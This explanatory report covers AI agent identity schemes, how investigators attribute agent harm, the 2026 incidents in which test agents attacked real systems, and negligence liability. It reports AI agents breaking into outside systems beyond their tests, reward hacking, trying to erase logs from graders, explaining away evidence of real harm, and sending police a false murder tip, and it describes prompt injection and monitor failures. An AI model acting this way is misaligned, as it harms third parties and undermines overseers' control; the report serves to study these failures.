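2. **Limits.** The credential allows orders from one supplier, up to $500, for one hour. It works only with a secret key that the agent holds, so a thief who copies the credential alone can't use it.
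3. **Use.** The agent presents the credential and signs its order with the key. The supplier checks the signature, the limits and the expiry time. It learns that the laboratory vouches for the agent, but it doesn't need the manager's name.
4. **Tracing.** If something goes wrong, investigators take the supplier's record to the laboratory, which looks up who approved the task.

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs all its outgoing web requests, according to Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, so a website can confirm that a request came from the agent. The website can't tell from the signature alone which customer was using the agent.

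The last step fails if the laboratory keeps no records or if someone else used the manager's login. The manager may also have approved the request without reading it, which NIST warns people start to do when an agent sends them too many requests.

### How far the standards have come

NIST's February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), proposed demonstrating how existing identity standards could apply to agents. Galluzzo (2026) said in a November conference session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, that the paper had drawn more than 600 formal responses. By then, NIST was planning a demonstration project and was still inviting comments.

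Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* explains that the proposal is about agents in businesses and other organisations. This is the easier case, because an employer knows its staff and can control which agents they run. A public website has little or no control over visiting agents' identities and may be unable to tell an agent from a human. NIST reports that the standards body FIDO is in the early stages of looking at ways to bind agents to the identities of ordinary users. Someone planning an attack is more likely to appear as an anonymous member of the public than as an employee with a managed agent.

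Governments are at different stages of developing ways to identify AI agents. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues report that China's internet regulator has called for a central registry of agents, and that a Chinese standards committee is developing national standards for agent identity. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that the US intelligence official Doug Cossa said the government had no unified system across agencies for identifying AI agents.

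### Do customer identity checks stop determined misusers?

Banks must verify their customers' identities under "know your customer" rules. AI companies vet customers most carefully when they want restricted capabilities, as with Anthropic's programmes for access to Mythos and OpenAI's for trusted cybersecurity users. They know much less about their other customers, which is why Anthropic couldn't enforce the June 2026 ban on foreign users customer by customer.

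Checks by AI companies don't reach people who run open-weight models themselves. Many of those people need to rent powerful computers, so cloud companies could check them instead. SB 1047's identity rule for computing clusters set its threshold at the computing power needed to train a covered model, but running a finished model takes far less. A lower threshold would cover more potential attackers, but it would also cover many ordinary businesses and still miss anyone who owns suitable hardware.

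Evidence on whether identity checks stop determined misusers is mostly indirect, and it isn't encouraging. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, write that every system of real-name registration has produced a black market in verified accounts. They expect the same of the Chinese system they helped build. A misuser can pay or coerce a real person to pass the check, or steal that person's identity. The check then works as designed, but the trace leads to the wrong person. A front company can likewise pass a check against a business registry, because it really is registered.

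Checks can still be worthwhile if they slow attackers down. Chan and colleagues describe a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and streaming it from many fake accounts. The fraud would have been harder if every account had needed a different verified identity. In the earlier invented example for estimating expected harm, slowing the replacement of banned accounts removed most of the added harm.

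The benefit of verifying identity depends on how long it takes an attacker to get another one. Red teams can't legally buy stolen documents, so estimates of this delay are least reliable for the attackers who matter most. The company has to ban the verified person as well as the account, or one stolen identity could support any number of new accounts.

### What identity checks cost lawful users

Anonymity protects people who have good reasons to hide their names. Chan and colleagues warn that reducing it could expose people to harassment, discourage whistleblowers and make people less willing to express new ideas. For example, an employee might want an AI model's help to understand documents that suggest fraud at work. If the provider holds a copy of the employee's passport and the conversation, the employee has to trust that nobody will ever link the two and tell the employer.

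Such records are also valuable to thieves. A thief who can match a stolen identity document to its owner's questions about their health or legal problems can do much more damage than with the document alone. Agent IDs create a further risk. Chan and colleagues point out that attackers could use leaked activity logs to learn which users are worth targeting and which websites their agents visit, then plant malicious instructions on those sites.

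Checks that require official papers exclude people who don't have them or are afraid to show them to a company or government. This matters little if only a few services ask for identification, but if most do, someone without papers may be unable to use an agent for ordinary tasks such as booking travel, even where no law requires registration.

These burdens fall on every lawful user, but a well-funded attacker can buy someone else's identity. Strict checks are therefore easier to justify for a small group of specialists who want help with dangerous work than for everyday use. Chan and colleagues similarly conclude that identity binding may not suit every use of agents and needs proportionate confidentiality rules.

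Cryptography can reduce some of the loss of privacy. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype in which an approved institution checks a user's identity and issues a signed credential. The user's software then produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. This lets a website confirm that the user passed the check without learning who the user is.

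The proof doesn't give an investigator a name either, so someone still needs a way to recover it. The prototype also publishes which agents belong to the same unnamed user, so anyone who identifies the user behind one agent could link that person to the rest.

### Splitting the secret between two agencies

A paper by He and colleagues describes a system that keeps users anonymous to companies but lets the authorities trace them. China built the system as national infrastructure and scheduled its public launch for the third quarter of 2026. The paper predates the launch, has no data from real use, and was written partly by staff of the institutions that run the system.

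A person first proves their identity, including with a facial check, to a service run by China's police ministry, the Ministry of Public Security. The ministry sends a reference number, rather than the person's name, to the State Information Center, a public institution under the state planning agency. The center links the number to the person's agents and issues each agent a credential. When a website requires it, the agent uses the credential to prove that it has a verified owner, and the website keeps a record.

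| Party | What it knows | What it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Website | The agent's public identifier, and that the agent has a verified owner | The owner's name and reference number |
| State Information Center | The reference number and the agents linked to it | The owner's name |
| Ministry of Public Security | The owner's name and reference number | Which agents the owner has |

To trace an agent, a legal authority orders the State Information Center to hand over the reference number, then orders the ministry to match it to a name. He et al. call this "split-knowledge binding" because neither agency alone can identify an agent's owner.

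The design protects people well against companies, because websites never receive names that they could sell or leak. A hacker who breaks into one agency's database gets only half of the link. An improper trace would require two orders and could leave a record at each agency.

The system protects people much less against the state. No technical barrier stops an improper request, so the protection depends on officials following the law. He and colleagues concede that a state able to compel both agencies can identify anyone. The system doesn't tell people when someone has traced them, and no single body can currently combine the two agencies' logs to review a whole trace.

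The split between the two agencies may be weaker than it looks. He et al. include law-enforcement bodies among the authorities that may trace an agent, and the ministry that holds the names also oversees the police. If police investigators can order a trace, the State Information Center is the only body outside the ministry that stands between them and a person's name.

Users' protection from the government therefore depends on whether courts or other independent bodies can refuse an improper tracing request. He and colleagues say the design is defensible only where oversight credibly constrains the tracing authority, and they decline to judge whether China meets that condition. The paper makes a good case that a country can hide users' names from companies, but without that judgment it gives a government critic little reason to feel safe.

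The power to trace people could also expand from serious crimes to minor offences or civil disputes. The State Information Center can already see all the agents that belong to one unnamed person, and it can revoke their credentials at the request of authorised government agencies. He et al. do not specify which agencies are authorised or how someone could appeal. They recommend an independent oversight body, regular reviews with expiry dates for tracing powers, and published statistics on traces.

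A stronger design would use cryptography to enforce the split. For example, five bodies could each hold part of a key, and at least three would have to cooperate to reveal a name. He and colleagues accept that this would resist abuse better, but note that it would be harder to run and that the state would probably appoint the bodies holding the key. Either design would offer more protection in a country where courts regularly refuse government requests.

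The drawback of this privacy is that victims can't find out who harmed them unless an authority agrees to run a trace. Someone who loses a small sum to a fraudulent agent may never get one. Traces also can't yet cross borders, because countries have no agreements to recognise each other's agent identities. He et al. argue that a country with strong legal protections should refuse trace requests from a country without them, unless the request meets the first country's standards.

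The system is also voluntary, and it records an agent's actions only when a service asks for proof or the agent signs what it does. That could help with fraud or broken contracts, where the agent has to deal openly with another party, but an agent breaking into a hospital's network would not present a credential. For the catastrophic attacks that SB 1047 was meant to prevent, a verified account with the model's provider would be more useful, because an attacker would need to open one unless they stole someone else's or ran a model independently.

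## When an AI agent causes harm, how can one tell whether the user or the model was the source?

An investigator who has traced an attack to a verified account still doesn't know whether the account's owner wanted it to happen. Suppose a hospital finds that an AI agent has copied patient records from its server, and the agent's provider identifies the customer as a market research firm. At least four things could have gone wrong:

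- The firm asked for the records.
- The firm asked for published statistics, and the agent overreached by breaking into the server to get better ones.
- A third party planted instructions to copy the records on a web page that the agent read. Security researchers call this prompt injection.
- The firm or the developer misconfigured the agent, for example by leaving it connected to a network it should never have reached.

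The hospital's server log could look the same in every case. To tell the cases apart, an investigator needs the agent's prompts (the instructions it received), a log of what it read and did, and the settings that controlled its access. It also helps to re-run the agent from some point in the log, often with one detail changed, to see whether it does the same thing again.

| Cause | What prompts and logs can show | What re-runs can show | What may stay unknown |
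|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | The request, and any rewording after a refusal | Whether the model does the same for anyone who asks | Who typed the request, and why |
| Overreach | A harmless request, and the step at which the agent went beyond it | How often the model does this under the same instructions | Why the model did it, and whether the user hoped it would |
| Planted instructions | The text the agent read before its behaviour changed | Whether the harm stops without that text | Who planted the text |
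| Misconfiguration | A gap between the access the agent had and the access it should have had | Whether the harm stops under the intended settings | Whether a better-behaved model would have held back |

Prompts are good evidence of a harmful request, especially if the user kept rewording it after refusals. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attempts to use Claude for purposes including fraud, surveillance and cyber operations, which the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. But a user who wants deniability can ask an agent to get figures "by any means" and let it choose the method. A user could even plant a hostile web page and blame a stranger for it.

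A log helps investigators find planted instructions only if it preserves the text the agent read, because the web page it came from may have changed since. A misconfiguration may leave no sign in the conversation, so investigators also need a record of the permissions and network settings in effect when the agent acted.

An investigator has to re-run the agent many times because a model's output varies. Suppose the agent copies the records in 40 of 100 re-runs with the suspicious web page. If it copies them in only 2 of 100 without the page, the page probably mattered. If it copies them in 38 of 100 without the page, the page probably made little difference. The investigator also needs the exact version of the model. For a closed model, only the provider can supply that, and the provider may be the company the victim wants to sue.

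### The incidents of 2026

In each incident below, an AI company was testing its own model, so the developer was also the user. It should have been easy to tell whether the user or the model was the source, because the company had fuller records than an outside investigator would usually get and no customer was trying to mislead it.

| Incident | What happened | Who found it | Time to discovery |
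|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents, July | They broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to a test | Hugging Face found the intrusion; OpenAI recognised its agents | 9 days after they entered Hugging Face's main systems |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6, January | It broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic, in August | About 7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target | Anthropic, on 24 July | Up to about 3 months |
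| Claude Mythos 5 | It published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed | Anthropic, on 24 July | Up to about 3 months |
| Internal Anthropic research model | It broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped | Anthropic, on 24 July | Up to about 3 months |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 18 July | It sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder | Anthropic, on 28 September | 72 days |

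Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. By contrast, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that neither of the two affected organisations the company had reached by 30 July had detected anything.

Anthropic began looking for intrusions only after OpenAI's public disclosure. It searched about 141,000 test runs and found three intrusions within a day, but the search missed some runs that had internet access. Staff found a fourth while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

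### What the companies had asked for

Most of the companies had asked for an attack, but none had asked for one on a real target. OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit software flaws. It had turned off some of the usual safeguards and was running the test in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. Its agents instead looked for the solutions online. OpenAI classifies this as reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well on a task.

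Training had encouraged such behaviour. OpenAI found one case in which it had asked an agent to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent got access to the original and copied it, and training rewarded the result. The test itself also contributed. Of its 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to attack systems outside the test could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the software and standing instructions that its customers get. The result is preliminary and suits OpenAI commercially, but it suggests that the set-up mattered a great deal.

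Anthropic's four intrusions began with a misconfiguration. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that built the tests, had left access open. The prompts also didn't specify which systems Claude was allowed to attack. An open connection can't fully explain a separate incident described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in which the UK's AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test and the model still took unauthorised actions.

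The false tip came from a harmless task. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up and carry out example tasks on random web pages, and one page had a police form for tips about an unsolved murder. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page contained no description of a perpetrator.

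Anthropic's instructions therefore had a gap, but the lie came from the model. The police software marked the tip as spam, and detectives never received it. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, nine days after finding the tip, and the department called the overall delay unacceptable. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

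None of these incidents is a clear case of planted instructions. The closest is the one in which OpenAI's agents left messages for one another on an internal service. OpenAI lists these messages among the causes because they led other agents away from their assigned tasks. For an agent, reading such a message is much like reading a web page with planted instructions, except that the text came from another agent rather than an outsider. An investigator who had only the log of the agent that read the message could easily blame an outsider for writing it.

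### Warning signs that people and models passed over

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the hacking test, but the people on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of the internal service. OpenAI took the service offline and changed some settings, but after it resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, agents were back on the internet the next day.

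The company concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. A 91-page outside review by METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, is of limited help here because it left out the alerts in May and June. OpenAI asked the reviewers to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

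In Anthropic's incidents, the models found signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised in its reasoning that the company was real, but assumed the company was part of the exercise and carried on. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then concluded that it was in a simulation. The research model eventually concluded that its target was real and stopped.

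### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic mainly blamed the set-up for the first three intrusions, calling them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It based this largely on the models' written reasoning, which kept describing the internet as simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. It also admitted that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

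Re-runs were a major reason Anthropic changed its mind. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and they classified 79% of the pieces as coming from real systems. In its reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly done so for only about 1%.

Anthropic also restarted the model from the point just before it committed to publishing the package, and added signs that the systems were real. The share of re-runs in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went outside the test in roughly 45% of re-runs, about as often as before. It abandoned its original route in every re-run only when told outright that the system was live on the public internet.

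In another experiment, Anthropic tested the effect of the missing limits in the prompt by inserting a reminder, close to the harmful actions, that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model never stopped without the reminder. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, and 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

These results point to both the prompt and the model as sources of the harm. One sentence missing from the prompt made a large difference, but a few turns of the model's own activity were often enough to cancel its effect. Anthropic suggested in July that clear limits would probably have kept Claude off the internet in the first place. That may still be true, because the re-runs started mid-attack and didn't test a limit set at the beginning.

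Re-runs can also make a model look worse than it did in the original log. The research model's decision to stop seemed reassuring in July, but it continued the attack in most re-runs, so the original outcome may have been lucky.

This method is limited because Anthropic had to simulate the systems' responses and relied on other language models to classify many of the results. Anthropic also interrupted the recorded runs with follow-up questions. It trusts the answers to these questions more than the re-runs because researchers have more experience interpreting such answers, but the answers changed with the wording of the questions. When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of real harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, the model withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time.

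### Did the agents hide what they did?

Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in any of its four intrusions. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic considers the effect small, but it is a reason not to assume that a model's answers are candid.

OpenAI's agents sometimes tried to hide their cheating from automated graders by erasing or altering their outputs and message logs. They described these attempts openly in their reasoning, and OpenAI found little sign that they were trying to deceive human reviewers. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately saw. Still, the attempts are a practical reason to keep logs where an agent can't reach them, as Zhao recommended.

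Even a complete log can mislead its reader. Anthropic tested a new automated monitor that reads models' reasoning after the fact. It would have missed the Mythos 5 intrusion because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. A judge or jury reading the same log could make the same mistake.

### When one agent is many

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) explain in *How to Count AIs* why "the agent" is often not a single actor. In their invented example, someone lets an AI agent improve a slow home internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of cheap open-source agents. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The open-source agents no longer exist, and the other systems all report that they stayed within the user's instructions.

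It isn't obvious how many AI actors are involved. Copies of a model start out identical but have different tasks and memories, and models from several companies can contribute to one plan. An agent that runs for months may also have its model, instructions and memory replaced one by one, until nothing of the original is left. Counting agents that share goals as one actor would make sense in principle, but nobody can yet read a model's goals from its weights, and two agents can behave alike while pursuing different goals.

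Arbel and colleagues divide the problem into "thin" and "thick" identity. Thin identity links each action by an AI to a human principal, the person or firm on whose behalf the AI acts. Thick identity distinguishes AI agents from one another by their goals, so that the law could penalise the agent itself, for instance by taking away money or computing power it controls.

Thin identity requires enough separation between agents that one person isn't blamed for what another person's agent did, but it doesn't require a theory of what an agent is. The link between an agent and its user also has to survive copying, delegation (including to models from other companies), deliberate concealment, and the agent being shut down. Even careful users may prefer that nobody can trace their agents' actions to them, since they risk liability simply by using an agent. Starting another copy of a model is also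 far easier than stealing a human identity.

OpenAI's incident was simple in this respect because every agent belonged to OpenAI. Had the agents belonged to different customers, responsibility would have been much harder to trace, because they shared the credentials they found and reused techniques from one another's tests. On 19 July, agents running a different model regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind. If each agent had worked for a different firm, one firm's agent would have found the password and another's would have used it, perhaps without either firm knowing about the other.

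Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", run by AIs and owned by identifiable humans. Any contract or payment would need the company's digital certificate, so it would be traceable to the owners. This could work well for commerce, but it has the same weakness as China's agent credentials, because an intruder has no reason to present identification.

They also argue that identifying human principals won't be enough, because people can't monitor every decision an agent makes. They expect agents that pursue goals to respond to penalties that interfere with those goals. The Mythos 5 re-runs give some reason to doubt this, because a model that explains away evidence that it is causing real harm might also explain away evidence that it will face a penalty.

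### Who is liable if nobody intended the harm?

The Trump administration wants to rely on existing liability law to keep AI companies careful, but that law may not cover an agent's independent acts. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's interviews with legal experts, who noted that the main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warned that "no one could be liable under current law" when an agent does something that would be criminal if a person did it.

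Whether this gap applies depends on which of the four causes was at work. A user who asks for a break-in intends it, and so does a stranger who plants instructions for one. The hacking law can apply to both if investigators find them. The gap appears when an agent overreaches or someone misconfigures it. OpenAI and Anthropic intended their models to attack test systems, and nothing in their reports suggests that anyone there intended an attack on an outside company.

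Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, offers one way to close the gap. An employer is generally liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work, even if it didn't order them, but not when an employee acts independently and serves no purpose of the employer's. By analogy, the companies in the 2026 intrusions would have a weak defence, because their agents attacked outside systems to complete their assigned tasks.

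The analogy may fail at an earlier step, because an employer answers for a wrong that its employee committed, and US law doesn't treat an AI system as capable of bearing responsibility for a wrong. A court might therefore find no wrongdoing for the company to answer for. Agency law also makes employers liable for their own carelessness in choosing or supervising an agent. That avoids the problem because the wrong is then the employer's.

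Negligence law works similarly. It requires a failure to take reasonable care that causes harm, but not intent, so Weil's warning is too broad if it covers civil claims against careless companies. A court could examine OpenAI's decision to let the test continue after the June alert, or Anthropic's failure to check that its test environments were offline. Weil's point is stronger where a company took reasonable care and its agent caused harm anyway, because the victim might then have no claim against anyone.

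California's AB 316 limits the defence that an AI system acted autonomously, so a company sued over an agent's overreach would find it harder to escape liability by arguing that nobody told the agent to do it. The victim still has to prove that the company did something wrong, such as taking too little care, and that this caused the harm. The law also doesn't settle how to divide the blame between the developer of a model and the business that used it, which the experts in Stanciuc's account considered unclear too. Members of Congress have since proposed bills on developers' liability, and at least one of the lawsuits that followed the incidents, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, relies on a California business statute.

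## What does "reasonable care" mean in negligence law, and is it the right test?

Negligence is a tort, a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation, and it applies to AI developers without any new statute. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. A company owes this duty to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk.

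The victim has to prove four things:

- Duty: the company had to take care to protect people like the victim from this kind of harm.
- Breach: the company took less care than a reasonable company would have taken.
- Causation: the harm wouldn't have happened without the breach and was a foreseeable result of it.
- Damage: the victim suffered a loss of a kind that the law compensates.

Suppose a criminal uses a developer's model to write a worm, a program that spreads by itself, and the worm destroys a hospital's computers. The damage is clear, because the hospital lost property. Causation is harder to prove, because the hospital has to show that better safeguards would probably have stopped the attack. If the criminal could have got the same worm from an open-weight model, the developer can reply that its carelessness made no difference, which is a legal version of the marginal risk argument.

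The hospital also has to know that a model was involved and who developed it. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a thief who uses AI to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was used. Failing to trace an attack can therefore protect a careless developer as well as the criminal.

Negligence law gives only limited protection against purely financial loss and emotional distress, so even a plainly careless company may not have to compensate people for them. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes a developer whose carelessness leads its AI sales agent to defraud a customer. Under existing doctrine, neither the developer nor anyone else would owe the customer compensation for negligence. If a hacker copies a company's data without damaging anything, the company might also have difficulty recovering its losses through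 a negligence claim.

### The Hand formula

Most negligence disputes turn on breach. The best-known account of it comes from the American judge Learned Hand, in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while the man in charge of it was ashore, and the court had to decide whether its owner should have kept someone on board. Hand compared the burden of the precaution, *B*, with the probability of the accident, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. Failing to take the precaution is negligent if:

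$$B < P \times L$$

Most safeguards reduce a risk without removing it, so the right comparison is with the loss that the safeguard prevents. If the yearly chance of harm is *P₀* without the safeguard and *P₁* with it, the safeguard is due if:

$$B < (P_0 - P_1) \times L$$

Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion harm from 1% to 0.2%. It reduces the expected yearly loss from $100 million to $20 million. That $80 million reduction is more than the safeguard costs, so the developer should adopt it. If both probabilities were a tenth as large, the safeguard would reduce the expected loss by only $8 million, and the developer could leave it out.

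| Invented scenario | Yearly chance of harm, without and with the safeguard | Expected loss prevented | Burden | Due? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 1% and 0.2% | $80 million | $50 million | Yes |
| Chances ten times smaller | 0.1% and 0.02% | $8 million | $50 million | No |
| Smaller chances, cheaper safeguard | 0.1% and 0.02% | $8 million | $1.75 million | Yes |
| Base case, but the safeguard also blocks useful work worth $40 million | 1% and 0.2% | $80 million | $90 million | No |

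Under the formula, a safeguard that costs $50 million and removes four-fifths of the risk is worth its cost only if the original chance of harm is above 0.625% a year, or one in 160. When an event has never happened, nobody can reliably tell a one in 160 chance from a one in 1,600 chance, so two honest experts could apply the formula correctly and reach opposite answers.

In the third row, the safeguard's cost falls to 3.5% of the original, as the computing cost of Anthropic's classifiers did. The safeguard would then cost $1.75 million, and the developer should have it as long as the original chance of harm was above roughly one in 4,600. This result is more encouraging because experts who disagree widely about the probability can still agree that the developer should have a cheap safeguard.

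The fourth row covers the burden on users, such as the biologists whose questions Fable 5 refused. A court that looked only at the developer's spending would demand too many safeguards.

Juries rarely do this arithmetic. A judge normally asks them what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same situation, and the formula is one way of explaining the answer. The probability still matters, because jurors who have just heard about a catastrophe may struggle to believe it once looked very unlikely.

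### What other companies do, and what statutes require

A court can avoid some of this guesswork by comparing the developer with its competitors. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts generally treat a failure to follow the industry's safety standards and customs as strong evidence of negligence. If every other leading developer screened biology requests with classifiers, a company that didn't would have trouble defending itself.

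Following industry custom is a weaker defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost the coal barges they were towing in a gale off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so the crews missed forecasts that would have sent them to shelter. Most tug owners didn't supply receivers at the time. Judge Hand still found the owners liable, because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device.

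The ruling is especially useful for AI because only a handful of companies train the most powerful models, so a few decisions can set the industry's custom. Anthropic and OpenAI have reserved the right to relax their requirements in response to a less careful competitor. If they did so, the customary level of care would drop, but a court could still find all three companies careless.

The comparison with radio fits some AI safeguards better than others. Radio receivers were cheap, anyone could buy one, and they plainly worked. Classifiers for models on a company's own servers come close to that description, but data filtering for the largest open-weight models does not, because researchers have tested it only on much smaller ones.

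Statutes can also define breach. If a developer violates a law designed to protect people against the harm that occurred, a court will often treat the violation as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. A developer that obeys the law can still be negligent, unless the legislature has decided otherwise. A law that requires a specific safeguard helps victims more than one that requires a company to publish its safety plans, because a victim relying on a publication requirement would have to argue that publishing the plans would have prevented the harm.

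### When a criminal chooses to do the harm

A developer can argue that the criminal, rather than the company, caused the harm. Lawyers call the criminal's act an intervening cause. Van der Merwe and colleagues report that courts now tend to accept this defence only if the developer couldn't have foreseen the misuse.

Leading developers would find it hard to claim in court that they never imagined someone misusing their models for biological weapons or cyberattacks, because their safety frameworks describe the people who might do this and the harm they might cause. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold even specifies an attacker with a basic technical background.

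Foreseeability is flexible, however, and a judge may call an injury unforeseeable because liability seems unfair. Some courts have even protected gun manufacturers from liability for foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought such liability would be bad for society or hard for courts to administer. States have disagreed about guns and could also disagree about AI, so victims of the same attack could receive compensation in one state but not in another.

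### The suits now before the courts

The incidents of 2026 led to several lawsuits, but the main ones about AI agents rely on laws other than negligence. Suits about people who used a chatbot to plan violence are more likely to test what reasonable care means. The four cases below were at an early stage in autumn 2026.

| Case | Main claims | Remedy sought | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
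| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology v. OpenAI | Unfair competition, based partly on California's hacking law | Injunction, no damages | Filed 29 September; OpenAI rejects the claims |
| Irreplaceable Education Fund and others v. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX | Unfair competition | Injunction | Filed in November |
| California v. OpenAI | Public nuisance; unfair competition through misleading statements | Injunction, surrender of profits, fines of $2,500 per violation | Filed 16 November; OpenAI says the state has singled it out |
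| Florida v. OpenAI and Sam Altman | Negligence, strict liability, public nuisance, deception | Damages, injunction, surrender of profits, penalties of up to $10,000 per violation | Filed 1 June; Florida asked for a temporary injunction on 28 September |

In September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion. California's hacking law covers anyone who "knowingly" enters a computer system without permission or causes someone else to. LASST has to show that OpenAI's staff had that knowledge, though none of them is known to have ordered the attack. It alleges that employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or "willful blindness", and points to OpenAI's decisions to switch off safeguards and to give the agents tasks they couldn't solve as intended (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit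 following Hugging Face hack*).

LASST also cites AB 316 to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents. That may not be enough, because removing a defence doesn't prove that anyone at OpenAI knew.

LASST's second problem is that California's Unfair Competition Law requires a private plaintiff to show its own injury, and LASST was not hacked. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST bases its injury on dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and the public about the incident. If the court finds this insufficient, the case could end without a ruling on OpenAI's conduct. Hugging Face would have a much clearer injury, but LASST's founder said the company was taking no action. An OpenAI spokesperson called the suit "completely without merit".

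In a case against five companies, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits argue more broadly that the companies don't understand their own systems, have no reliable way to control them and must therefore stop causing these risks. The nonprofits' lawyers include LASST and Gerstein Harrow, the law firm that worked with LASST on the September case.

The nonprofits' argument implies that the only adequate precaution may be not to develop such a model. Under the Hand formula, the burden of that precaution would be the model's full value to the company and to everyone who would have used it. A court would need strong evidence about the danger to conclude that this burden is justified.

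California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance, which broadly means an unreasonable interference with the public's health, safety or other shared rights. This claim lets the state act on a danger to everyone without waiting for an individual victim to sue. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, reports that the state considers the attack foreseeable. OpenAI had told Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. Only the losses of control before July bear on whether OpenAI should have expected this attack.

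OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). As a legal defence, this would be an appeal to custom, and *The T.J. Hooper* shows why a court might reject it. OpenAI also said it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the incident.

Florida's suit against OpenAI is the most direct test of the two liability rules, because the state pleads both negligence and strict liability. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) counts ten claims in more than 80 pages. According to NBC Palm Springs (2026), one of the state's allegations is that the gunman in a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University consulted ChatGPT about targets and tactics.

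Other plaintiffs describe OpenAI's alleged failure differently. A North Carolina lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT fed a woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote a "personalized plan" for murdering him, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*. In another suit, a woman alleges that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to produce false clinical reports about her and sent them to her family and clients, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). British Columbia argues that OpenAI could have prevented a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge by warning the police about the shooter's use of ChatGPT.

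These claims concern different precautions. A model can refuse to write a murder plan if it recognises the request. It's harder to recognise that a clinical report is false and that the user will send it to someone's clients. A duty to warn the police would require the company to monitor conversations and judge which users are dangerous, which would reduce users' privacy. A ruling on one precaution may offer little guidance on the others.

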